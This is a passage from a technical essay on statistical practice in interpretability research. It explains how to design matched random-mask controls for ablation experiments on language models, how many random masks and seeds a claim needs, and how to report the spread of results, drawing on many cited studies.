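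Random removal does almost nothing in these experiments, whereas it clearly harmed GPT-2 small. One reason is that these experiments remove a much smaller share of the weights. The GPT-2 masks removed about one weight in 200, while 1,000 weights are one in eight million of Llama's. Removing so few weights at random could hardly damage the model, so almost any effect on the target behaviour will exceed the random baseline. The small changes in general abilities after removing the selected weights are more informative than that comparison, because they show that the intervention did not work by damaging the whole model.

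## How should the random mask be drawn?

"Random, at equal sparsity" can describe several different controls. Two masks can select the same number of weights and still differ in which matrices the weights belong to, how large they are, and whether they connect to each other. Any of these differences could make a learned mask more harmful than a random one, even if the learned mask has no special connection to the target behaviour. A matched random mask rules out such an explanation by copying the property in question:

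| What the control copies | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of elements | Removing this many elements does as much harm anywhere | The search chose a sensitive part of the model |
| Number in each module | Some modules are more sensitive than others | The search chose the largest weights in each module |
| Number in each module, and weight magnitudes | Large weights matter more than small ones | The selected weights matter for every behaviour |
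| Number of edges, on complete paths | The random circuit fails because it is disconnected | The circuit uses generally important paths |
| The whole search, for another target | Any mask from this search would do similar harm | The mask damages a wider behaviour than the one tested |

### The same number of elements

At a minimum, the random mask should remove the same number of elements as the mask being tested, because damage does not always grow in proportion to the number removed. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of neurons that the whole model depends on. In Llama-3.2-1B they found four such neurons. Zeroing any three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A random mask that removed even one element fewer than the tested mask could miss a jump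 like this.

Zeroing between three and seven neurons was enough to cause a collapse in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, zeroing three raised perplexity from 10.2 to 22,400. As a control, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons and averaged the results over ten trials. Perplexity rose only gradually, so the number of neurons zeroed cannot explain the collapse.

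The control is less useful for telling whether those exact neurons matter or only their location. The largest model has more than 1.1 billion neurons by the researchers' count, which includes the outputs of components throughout the network, so a uniform draw of 1,000 would contain one of the three critical neurons about once in 400,000 attempts. The critical neurons lie mostly near the two ends of the network, in the outputs of the down-projection, the matrix that converts an MLP layer's activations back into a vector for the residual stream. Other MLP matrices are much less sensitive. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the 100 highest-ranked neurons in those matrices raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5, while zeroing the four critical neurons raised it to 387,000. Random neurons from the same down-projections would therefore make a more informative control than random neurons from the whole model.

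### The same number in each module

A uniform random mask can be distributed across matrices very differently from the mask found by a search. Suppose a search covers the large matrices in the upper half of GPT-2 small, about 42.5 million weights, and its mask selects 1% of them, or 425,000. Suppose also that this mask selects 8% of the 590,000 weights in the last attention output matrix, or 47,000. This matrix writes the results of the last block's attention heads to the residual stream. A uniform random mask of the same total size selects only about 5,900 weights from it on average, with a standard deviation of about 76, so no realistic number of draws would produce a mask with 47,000.

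Now suppose removing 47,000 random weights from this matrix raises target perplexity by 30, removing 5,900 raises it by 4, and removing random weights elsewhere has no effect. If the learned mask raises perplexity by 40, it looks ten times as harmful as the uniform mask. But a random mask that selects 8% of this matrix and 0.9% of the others raises perplexity by 30, so three quarters of the learned mask's effect would come from how many weights it removes from this matrix and a quarter from which weights it removes.

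Learned masks are uneven. In GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues' learned masks were densest in the first and last of the six blocks they searched, particularly in the attention matrices. Their random masks therefore copied the sparsity of each module. However, the learned masks were also unusually dense in head 10 of the seventh block and heads 1 and 9 of the twelfth. A random mask that copies only a module's sparsity spreads the same total number of weights across all the module's heads. Copying the number of weights in each head would be a stricter test.

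Random masks had very different effects at similar sparsities. Those for the target groups "statement" and "representation" had average sparsities of 98.2% and 98.1%, and were tested on the same 50 control facts. The masks for "statement" left perplexity on these facts unchanged on average (range −3.5 to 3.4), while those for "representation" raised it by an average of 46.2 (range 30.6 to 66.2). Different distributions over modules may explain this, but with three masks per group it could also be chance.

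Location can even reverse a conclusion. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all the layers of one attention type from Qwen3.5-0.8B and compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers. Of the model's 24 layers, 6 use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, a more efficient mechanism whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.6 on Wikipedia text and an average accuracy of 47.6% on five benchmarks.

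| Layers removed | Perplexity, chosen layers | Perplexity, random layers (5 draws) | Accuracy, chosen layers | Accuracy, random layers (3 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with linear attention | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| 6 with ordinary attention | 625 | 41,154 | 21.0% | 20.6% |

One of the five random draws makes the attention layers look far less important than random ones. That draw removed the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, which raised the random average to 41,154. The other four draws kept the first layer and averaged 350, so they were less harmful on average than removing the attention layers, which gave 625. The first layer uses linear attention, so it is never in the attention set, but a random set of six includes it a quarter of the time. Borobia and colleagues warn that this control varies too much for a firm conclusion.

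The comparison for 18 layers is also weak because any 18 of the 24 layers must include at least 12 with linear attention, so the random sets consist mostly of the layers they are compared with. This overlap is negligible for a mask that selects 1% of the weights, but it increases with the share selected, which makes a random control less informative.

Attention heads can pose the same problem as the first layer. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that a particular skill depends on. They zeroed random groups of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the five heads with the largest estimates lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems by 40.6 percentage points, from 78.5%. Zeroing five random heads lowered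 it by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. On four general benchmarks, the average loss was about one point in both cases. The paper's results generally cover three seeds.

Three of the model's 1,024 heads were important for almost everything. Zeroing one of them lowered average accuracy by 81 points on two mathematics tests and by 38 points on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues excluded these "universal heads" from their selection, and a fair control should exclude them too. Five random heads would include one of the three in about 1.5% of draws, so a few draws will usually miss them, but a single draw that includes one could dominate the average. The control could also draw heads from the same blocks as the selected ones. Two heads in neighbouring blocks in the middle of the model accounted for about 35 of the 40.6 points, and zeroing random heads from those blocks would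 show whether other heads there matter as much.

### Weights of the same magnitude

Even within one matrix, a learned mask may do more damage than a random one simply because it selects larger weights. Setting a weight w to zero takes w·x out of a neuron's input sum, where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. If these activations vary independently around zero with variance v, removing a set of weights changes the sum by an amount whose average square is

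v · Σ w²,

where the sum runs over the removed weights. Suppose that 90% of the weights in a matrix have a magnitude of 0.1 and the other 10% have a magnitude of 0.4. The average of w² is then 0.025. If the learned mask contains only large weights, its average is 0.16, so the squared disturbance is 6.4 times as large as with a random mask of the same size.

To match magnitudes, a researcher can sort the weights of each matrix into narrow ranges of magnitude, count how many the learned mask includes from each range, and draw the same number at random from the remaining weights in that range. This may be impossible for the largest weights if the learned mask includes most of them. Matching |w| multiplied by the typical size of the input x is better still, since a large weight has little effect if its input is almost always close to zero.

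Bayazit and colleagues did not match their random masks to the selected weights by magnitude. The 2026 experiments on harmful responses and sycophancy used random weights that matched the selected ones in both location and magnitude. Removing these random weights did not reduce harmfulness, so neither location nor magnitude explains the effect of the selected weights on harmful responses.

A simple ranking can serve a similar purpose when the elements are neurons. In the 70-billion-parameter models, Qin and colleagues also zeroed the neurons with the largest activations. Perplexity rose faster than when they zeroed random neurons, but zeroing even 1,000 of the most active neurons did not cause a collapse like the one from zeroing the critical set. If the critical neurons had simply been the most active ones, zeroing the top-ranked neurons would have caused a similar collapse.

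### Random edges that connect input to output

A random edge mask can fail for a trivial reason when researchers run a circuit on its own, because an edge affects the prediction only if it lies on a path within the circuit from the input to the output. Suppose removed edges carry activations from a corrupted text, and the circuit has no edges into a particular head. That head's output is then the same as in the corrupted run, so keeping the edges that leave it makes no difference.

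At high sparsity, many randomly drawn circuits have no complete path from input to output. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuit for written instructions in CodeLlama-13B has 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges. In the full model, 1,640 edges lead to the final prediction, one from each head and MLP layer. A uniform random draw of 1,041 edges contains 0.44 of these on average, and about 64% of draws contain none. Most of these random circuits therefore cannot influence the answer, and almost any connected circuit would outperform them.

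In a stronger control, researchers draw random paths from the token embeddings to the final prediction until the circuit has the required number of edges. However, if each step can jump to any later component with equal probability, most paths skip most of the blocks and may be much shorter than those in the learned circuit. Connectivity matters less when researchers remove the chosen edges instead of keeping only those edges, because every edge in the full model is part of a complete path.

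Another way to reduce the problem is to select inputs separately for each neuron. Knittel and Pfister (2026) did this in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* for every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They scored each earlier neuron or attention output by how strongly it aligns with the receiving neuron's input weights and how much its activation varies. They kept the highest-scoring inputs, replaced the others with their average values in all layers at once, and measured perplexity on MiniPile, a varied collection of texts.

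One control kept random inputs, and the other kept the inputs with the most variable activations, regardless of the receiving neuron. Replacing only a quarter of the connections at random raised perplexity noticeably, while the full score left it almost unchanged. Ranking by variance was a much stronger control. Its results came close to those of the full score when neurons kept between 5% and 10% of their inputs in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and between 15% and 25% in Qwen. At those levels, choosing inputs for each neuron individually had lost most of its advantage over keeping the most variable ones, which a comparison with only random inputs would not have shown.

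### A mask learned for another target

Matching controls only for properties the researcher has thought of. A mask learned for another target can also share properties the researcher missed, because it comes from the same search, with the same loss and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. If this mask damages the original target behaviour as much as the target's own mask does, the search has probably found weights that matter for all examples of that kind.

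Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used both this control and a random one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. The two models in the study have about 6,000 experts each, and the router uses 8 of the 128 in each layer. The researchers asked factual questions in 12 to 42 languages, and looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. They muted up to 25 experts per question and asked again. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong:

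| Experts muted | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Found for the same question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The results cover 381 questions for GLM-4.5-Air and 325 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each question, the researchers drew a random set of experts of the same size, excluding the layers near both ends of the model that their search had skipped. The experts found for another question did only two to three points more harm than random ones, so most of the effect is specific to the question rather than due to a general role in answering questions.

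However, neither control matches experts by how much the model uses them for the question being tested. The router picks only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for any one token, and muting any of the others has no direct effect on that token. A stronger control would mute experts that the search did not select but that the router uses as often as the selected ones for the same question.

A mask learned for another target can do less damage than a random mask, because the search may have trained it to preserve other facts. In the head-tuning test on two halves of a question set, for example, the mask that Bayazit and colleagues learned for the first half lowered accuracy on the second by 7.0 points, while a random mask lowered it by 8.0. If a learned mask is specific to its target, it should therefore damage that target more than either a random mask or a mask learned for another target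 does.

The choice of the other target also matters. If the two targets are nearly identical, the same weights may serve both, and the control will hide a real effect. A control target that has little in common with the first cannot show whether the mask affects a whole category of facts. The ten groups of facts in the GPT-2 study would suit this comparison well, because the control facts share no entities with any target group, so a mask for "building" was never trained to spare the facts in the "location" group. Testing each of the seven WordNet masks on the other six WordNet groups would give 42 comparisons per seed without any new searches.

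### Perplexity or accuracy?

A rise in perplexity on the target facts is the intended effect, but a rise on Wikipedia articles or MiniPile indicates general damage, so a specific learned mask should raise perplexity there no more than a random mask does. Borobia and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Knittel and Pfister all use perplexity on general text to compare their selections with random ones. Those comparisons measure the model's overall ability to predict text, so they cannot show that a selection is specific to one behaviour.

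Perplexity and accuracy can also change by very different amounts, because accuracy depends only on whether the model's answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.4 and the three wrong options 0.2 each. If all four probabilities fall by a factor of ten, the model still chooses the correct option, but perplexity on that option rises from 2.5 to 25. If the correct option instead has a probability of 0.30 and the closest wrong option has 0.28, swapping the two probabilities makes the answer wrong but raises perplexity only from 3.3 to 3.6.

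Accuracy also stops falling once a model is reduced to guessing, whereas perplexity can keep rising. This explains why average accuracy for Qwen3.5-0.8B was about 20% whether the linear-attention layers or the attention layers were removed, even though perplexity was more than 400 times as high without the linear-attention layers. With either set removed, the model scored 25% or less on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy could not show which removal was worse, and both of the enormous perplexities came from models that no longer worked.

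A modest rise in perplexity can accompany a severe loss of ability. Borobia and colleagues also tested Falcon-H1-0.5B, which combines attention with another mechanism in every block. Removing attention raised perplexity only from 5.6 to 17.7, but accuracy fell from 56.8% to 22.8% on MMLU and from 40% to zero on GSM8K. Long calculations are especially vulnerable because one error can spoil the answer. If a model has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, it solves a 100-step problem correctly 37% of the time. At 0.97 per step this falls to 5%, while perplexity on the correct steps rises only from 1.01 to 1.03.

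A comparison with random masks should measure perplexity and accuracy on both target and control examples. Accuracy should also be corrected for answers that change by chance. Bandarkar and colleagues found that muting experts turned 3% to 4% of originally wrong answers into correct ones, even when the experts were chosen at random. They subtracted this percentage from the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong. In GLM-4.5-Air, this left 44.1% for the selected experts and 1.1% for random ones.

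### Activations outside the normal range

Zeroing part of a model can push activations far from their usual range. The model may then fail because later layers receive unfamiliar input, not because it lacks the information the removed part carried. Using zeros for the random mask too may not cancel this effect, since the learned mask may contain neurons whose usual activations are further from zero.

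The first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B may be such a case. It changes the vector passing through it by about twice the vector's original length, while the other layers' changes average between 0.5 and 0.6 times the original length. Skipping the first layer therefore gives the next one a very unusual input, which could account for much of the perplexity of 204,370.

Qin and colleagues considered a similar objection to their critical neurons. They repeated the experiment at three numerical precisions, found almost identical perplexities, and concluded that the neurons were not merely outliers in scale. This makes rounding errors an unlikely cause, but a neuron whose normal activation is extremely large would give the same result at every precision. Replacing the activations with their averages would test the scale explanation more directly.

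Bair and colleagues ran this test on their mathematics heads. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 36.3 points when they replaced the heads' outputs with averages and by 40.6 points when they used zeros, so unusual activations explain little of the effect. Bandarkar and colleagues addressed the problem by lowering a muted expert's score to the minimum in its layer. The router then chose another expert and rescaled the weights of the chosen ones, so the layer's output remained a normal mixture of eight experts.

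A weight mask allows a similar correction. Removing a weight w subtracts w·x from the neuron's input sum at every token, where x is the activation that w multiplies. Adding w·x̄ to the neuron's bias, where x̄ is the average of x over ordinary text, restores the average input, so the mask removes only the variation that the weight carried. If a learned mask still does more harm than a matched random mask after both receive this correction, a shift in average activations cannot explain the difference.

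## How many random masks and seeds does a claim need, and how should the spread be reported?

A matched random mask is still only one draw, and another draw might do more or less damage. The Monte Carlo p-value turns a comparison with several random masks into a test. Suppose a researcher tests B random masks, and b of them do at least as much damage as the learned mask. Then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

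The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis that the learned mask is an ordinary draw from the same distribution as the random masks. If that hypothesis is true, the learned mask and the B random masks are all equally likely to be the most damaging, so the learned mask is the most damaging with probability 1/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.25 with three random masks, 0.05 (the usual threshold) with 19, and 0.01 with 99.

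A common mistake is to report b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces more false positives than the threshold allows. With 20 random masks and a threshold of 0.05, the learned mask passes even if one random mask matches or beats it, so a search no better than random passes with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With three random masks, b/B is zero whenever the learned mask beats all three, which happens by chance a quarter of the time.

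Drawing more random masks does not always increase the test's power (*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, 2026). At a threshold of 0.05, the learned mask must beat every random mask when there are 19 or 38 of them, but with 39 it may fail to beat one. Suppose that 2% of all random masks do at least as much damage as the learned one. The test then detects the difference 68% of the time with 19 masks, 46% with 38 and 82% with 39. Good choices for the number of random masks, B, are therefore 19, 39, 59 and 99, which make 0.05 × (B + 1) a whole number.

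Testing a random mask takes little compute because it requires no training. The software of Shi and colleagues can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU. By contrast, each mask search by Bayazit and colleagues took at least 40,000 training steps, yet they drew only one random mask per search.

The same formula works with other controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses it to compare a trained network with networks with random weights. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. Every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A small p-value is evidence only against the alternative explanation that the controls test.

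### Beating 90% of random circuits

Shi and colleagues test a stronger claim, that a circuit beats at least a chosen share q* of all random circuits. If a circuit beats exactly 90% of them, it wins n comparisons in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.052 for 28 comparisons and 0.047 for 29, so a circuit that wins every comparison needs at least 29 to support the claim at the 5% level. Nineteen wins out of 19 give a Monte Carlo p-value of 0.05, but 0.135 in this test. The minimum number of comparisons without a loss is 14 for a share of 80%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and set q* at 0.9, so a circuit could lose up to four comparisons and still pass.

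They use this method in two of their five tests, sufficiency and partial necessity:

| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of examples | do not contradict the null hypothesis |
| Independence | The remaining model's scores have no statistical relation to the full model's | do not contradict it |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge in over 90% of comparisons | do not contradict it for any edge |
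| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | contradict it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | contradict it |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit to create irrelevant edges, then remove one of these edges and record how much the score changes. For the independence test, they measure how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then repeat the measurement after shuffling one set.

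In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so too little data can make a flawed circuit pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. They applied the three tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's, compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
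| List reversal, compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction: repeating an earlier sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than: completing a later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring: naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |

The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of examples, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3% to 10%. Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but they report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones, so its minimality is doubtful. They also report a p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit on the independence test, because they calculated it as b/B.

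The four circuits did better against random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits 90% of the model's size. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% of the model's size. Removing any of the four did significantly more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed this test when the random circuits could include any of the model's edges.

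When Shi and colleagues ablated edges with corrupted activations, removing every edge in the model did less harm than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This result casts doubt on the measure of harm, and testing more random circuits would not resolve that doubt. The anomaly disappeared under zero ablation.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later applied the sufficiency test, with q* at 0.8, to circuits of attention heads. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size, and the docstring circuit passed up to 80%. The three circuits contained 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the nodes. The abstract describes them as "80% more faithful" than random circuits, but 80% is the share of random circuits they beat. Hsu and colleagues repeated the random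 sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits, even winning all ten comparisons would give a p-value of 0.107. Reaching the 5% level would require at least 14 comparisons, all of them wins.

### What an average over seeds hides

The average rise of 590.9 in GPT-2 small's perplexity on WordNet facts combines seven fact sets with three search seeds each. The results for each set, with the range over seeds in brackets, were:

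| Fact set | Original perplexity | ΔPPL, learned masks | ΔPPL, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 51.9 | 62.3 (13.2 to 114.1) | 5.8 (3.0 to 10.2) |
| Communication | 96.3 | 104.8 (61.1 to 165.9) | 5.0 (−2.4 to 10.1) |
| Change | 109.7 | 567.2 (38.7 to 1,405.6) | 33.9 (25.7 to 43.3) |
| Statement | 170.2 | 152.5 (53.5 to 248.7) | 15.6 (−0.3 to 34.6) |
| Location | 198.0 | 810.5 (469.2 to 1,200.7) | 18.8 (−15.8 to 55.8) |
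| Representation | 210.7 | 221.8 (115.5 to 334.4) | 48.8 (11.4 to 80.3) |
| Magnitude | 299.9 | 2,216.9 (1,730.7 to 2,665.1) | 41.9 (21.1 to 70.4) |

The median of the seven averages is only 221.8. The "magnitude" set accounts for 54% of the total, and without it the average would be 320. In six sets, every learned mask raised perplexity more than every random mask did. The exception is "change", where the weakest learned mask raised perplexity by 38.7 and the strongest random mask raised it by 43.3.

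The larger models had only two seeds per set, and some averages are far from both results. In GPT-2 medium, the average perplexity rise of 139.9 for "communication" comes from one mask that lowered perplexity by 2.5 and another that raised it by 282.3. Both random masks did more damage than the first mask. For "location" in the same model, the average of 432.2 comes from rises of 48.0 and 816.3. The two random masks gave 35.2 and 76.1, so the weaker search did no better than a random draw.

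### Measuring the effect on a log scale

Part of the difference between fact sets comes from their original perplexities. The fall in average log-probability corrects for this:

log drop = log((original perplexity + ΔPPL) / original perplexity).

A log drop of 0.69 means that the probability of the correct word halved, whatever it was at the start. With three seeds, the middle ΔPPL equals three times the mean minus the minimum and maximum, so the published figures are enough to calculate the log drop for every seed:

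| Fact set | Log drop, learned masks | Log drop, random masks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.72 (0.23 to 1.16) | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Communication | 0.71 (0.49 to 1.00) | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Change | 1.38 (0.30 to 2.63) | 0.27 | 1.11 |
| Statement | 0.61 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Location | 1.58 (1.21 to 1.96) | 0.08 | 1.50 |
| Representation | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Magnitude | 2.12 (1.91 to 2.29) | 0.13 | 1.99 |

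The results for learned masks agree with the rounded log-probability changes that Bayazit and colleagues report. "Building" had the smallest rise in perplexity but ranks in the middle by drop in log probability. Its drop is about as large as that for "representation", where perplexity rose more than three times as much. For the ConceptNet set about swimming, perplexity rose by 276.8, over four times as much as for "building", but log probability fell by 0.43, the smallest drop of all ten sets.

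The log scale also reduces the influence of extreme results, which can change the conclusion of a test. In the WordNet sets, the largest average ΔPPL is 36 times the smallest, while the largest log drop is only 3.5 times the smallest. Averaged over the seven sets, learned masks raised perplexity by 567 more than random masks, with a 95% confidence interval from −135 to 1,269. This interval includes zero, even though the difference was positive in every set, because the "magnitude" set makes the standard deviation larger than the average. On the log scale, the average difference is 0.98, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.52, which excludes zero. This means that removing the learned weights left the correct word with about 37% of the probability it had after random removal, with an interval from 22% to 64%.

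Comparisons between models change too. The following figures are averages over the three sets that Bayazit and colleagues tested at every size:

| Model | Seeds per set | ΔPPL, learned | Log drop, learned | Log drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | +379 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 2 | +256 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Large | 2 | +5,780 | 3.25 | 0.07 |
| XL | 2 | +537 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Measured by ΔPPL, suppression was a third weaker in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but the log drops were equal. ΔPPL was only 42% higher in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small, while the log drop was twice as large. Suppression was strongest in GPT-2 Large by both measures, but it exceeded suppression in XL by a factor of eleven in ΔPPL and 1.6 in log drop.

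### Which source of variation does the spread cover?

Results can vary with the search seed, the random mask drawn, the fact set and the evaluation text. A spread measured across only one of these supports claims only about variation from that source.

Runs with different seeds on the same fact set share its sentences and whatever makes those facts easy or hard to suppress, so they show how reliably the search works on that set but are not independent evidence about other sets. We can estimate both kinds of variation from the 21 log drops for WordNet, which cover three seeds on each of seven sets. The variance between seeds on the same set averages 0.286, although more than two thirds of it comes from the "change" set. The variance of the seven set averages is 0.340. Seed noise contributes 0.095 of that (0.286/3), which leaves 0.245 for real differences between sets. The standard deviations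 are therefore 0.53 between seeds and 0.49 between sets.

These estimates are rough, but they can help plan an experiment. With S sets and k seeds per set, the standard error of the overall average is

√((0.245 + 0.286/k) / S).

Seven sets with three seeds each give a standard error of 0.22. Treating the 21 results as independent would give 0.16, which is too small. Using thirty seeds per set would require 210 searches and reduce the standard error only to 0.19. Running one search on each of 21 different sets would give 0.16, also with 21 searches. For a claim about facts in general, extra searches are therefore more useful on new fact sets than on new seeds. A few sets still need several seeds to show how often the search fails.

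Training the model also involves chance. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 125 copies of BERT that vary in pretraining and fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed explained 38% of the variance on two tasks and 13% on a third, and the fine-tuning seed explained more. The paper concludes that each repetition must include every random stage that the compared methods re-run. All the masks for GPT-2 small come from one set of pretrained weights, so their spread cannot show whether another pretraining run would give similar results.

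*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests how much results depend on the random draw when masks remove parts of particular weight matrices. The researchers drew five random masks for each of 16 combinations of layer and matrix in Gemma-3-1B, and collected 1,600 responses. No single extreme mask explained the differences between matrices, but the variation between masks was too large to ignore. The amount of variation can also depend on the test. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 3.9 points on arithmetic and 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a likely continuation.

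The unit of analysis in these comparisons is the mask, but it is easy to use the evaluation text instead. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares selected neurons with matched random ones using paired t-tests over 100 texts. A small p-value means the difference would probably hold on similar texts with the same neurons, but another random set might give a different result. With enough text, even two random masks would differ significantly. Similarly, Bair and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6.8 points for their mathematics heads, but this measures variation across four random samples of test questions, not across repeated searches for the heads.

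The data used in the search are another source of variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) draw 100 bootstrap datasets and repeat the whole circuit search on each. They vary settings such as the pruning rule separately, because these are the researcher's choices, not sampling noise. They also point out that Shi and colleagues test only a fixed circuit, so their tests don't cover variation in the search.

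### Why paired comparisons help

A paired comparison tests the learned and random masks under the same conditions and analyses the difference. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the reason:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

If X and Y rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and their difference varies less. Suppose two models' log-perplexities each have a standard deviation of 0.5 across passages, and their correlation is 0.98. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 if we evaluate both models on the same passages, compared with 0.71 if we evaluate them on different ones.

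*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends sharing seeds and data splits between methods where this makes sense. But a mask search and a random draw use random numbers differently, so giving them the same seed does not make their results comparable. A useful pair shares the fact set, the evaluation text and the number of weights in each module. Bayazit and colleagues matched each random mask to one learned mask in this way. On the WordNet sets, pairing reduces the standard deviation of the difference only from 0.59 to 0.57, because the random masks had small effects everywhere. Pairing should help more on ordinary text, where the difficulty of a passage affects both models.

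When a search has many random masks, the researcher can estimate the effect by subtracting their average log drop from the learned mask's log drop. For "location", the random masks' log drops had a standard deviation of 0.17. With 20 masks, their average would have a standard error of about 0.04, so drawing more would hardly improve the estimate, though it would allow a smaller p-value.

### Range, standard deviation and confidence interval

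The same three seeds can look precise or uncertain depending on how a researcher summarises them. For "change", the log drops were 0.30, 1.21 and 2.63, with a mean of 1.38:

| Summary | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | 0.30 to 2.63 | the results of these three searches |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | how much individual searches vary |
| Standard error | 0.68 | how precisely three searches estimate the mean |
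| 95% confidence interval | −1.53 to 4.29 | plausible values for the mean over all seeds |

The confidence interval assumes that the log drops follow a normal distribution. It is wide partly because three results are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. More seeds tend to widen the range but narrow the confidence interval, while the standard deviation settles near a fixed value. The range from three seeds has a 75% chance of containing the median over all seeds, and the range from six has a 97% chance. A fourth seed has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three.

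A bootstrap does not solve the problem of too few seeds. Resampling three results with replacement gives the lowest one three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. The simplest 95% bootstrap interval, which cuts off 2.5% at each end, therefore runs from the lowest result to the highest. *When +1% Is Not Enough* uses a corrected version of the bootstrap, but that version also needs enough runs.

The number of seeds also limits how small a p-value a paired test can give. If learned and random masks are equally harmful, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so three seeds all give positive differences with probability 1/8. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five seeds, and a two-sided test needs six. An unpaired test can reach exactly 0.05 with three learned and three random masks, but only if every learned mask beats every random one, which happens by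 chance with probability 1/20.

A report should state what each range or interval covers. In Bayazit and colleagues' results, the brackets for a single fact set give the minimum and maximum over seeds, but the brackets for the WordNet average give the lowest and highest set averages, 62.3 and 2,216.9. The individual searches ranged more widely, from 13.2 to 2,665.1.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests combining several sources of variation in one interval by bootstrapping the test data separately for each seed and pooling the results. For mask experiments, a researcher could resample fact sets, then seeds within each set, then evaluation sentences.

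### Showing that control facts are unharmed

A nonsignificant change on control facts does not establish specificity, because a small experiment can miss real damage. In an equivalence test, researchers set the largest acceptable change in advance, then test whether the true change is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* uses a standard version, TOST (two one-sided tests). At the 5% level, a result passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the acceptable limits.

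For the seven WordNet sets, the average change in control perplexity was −0.2, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 1.0. The original perplexity was 73.2, so the masks would pass a test with limits of ±5%, or ±3.7. But all seven results use the same 50 control facts, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint favoured masks that had little effect on those facts, so a test on new control facts would be stronger.

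Two runs are too few for this kind of test. With two runs per method, both differences were sometimes identical, which made the estimated standard error zero and the test undefined. This happened in up to 6% of the subsets the paper examined on one task.

### Several tests at once

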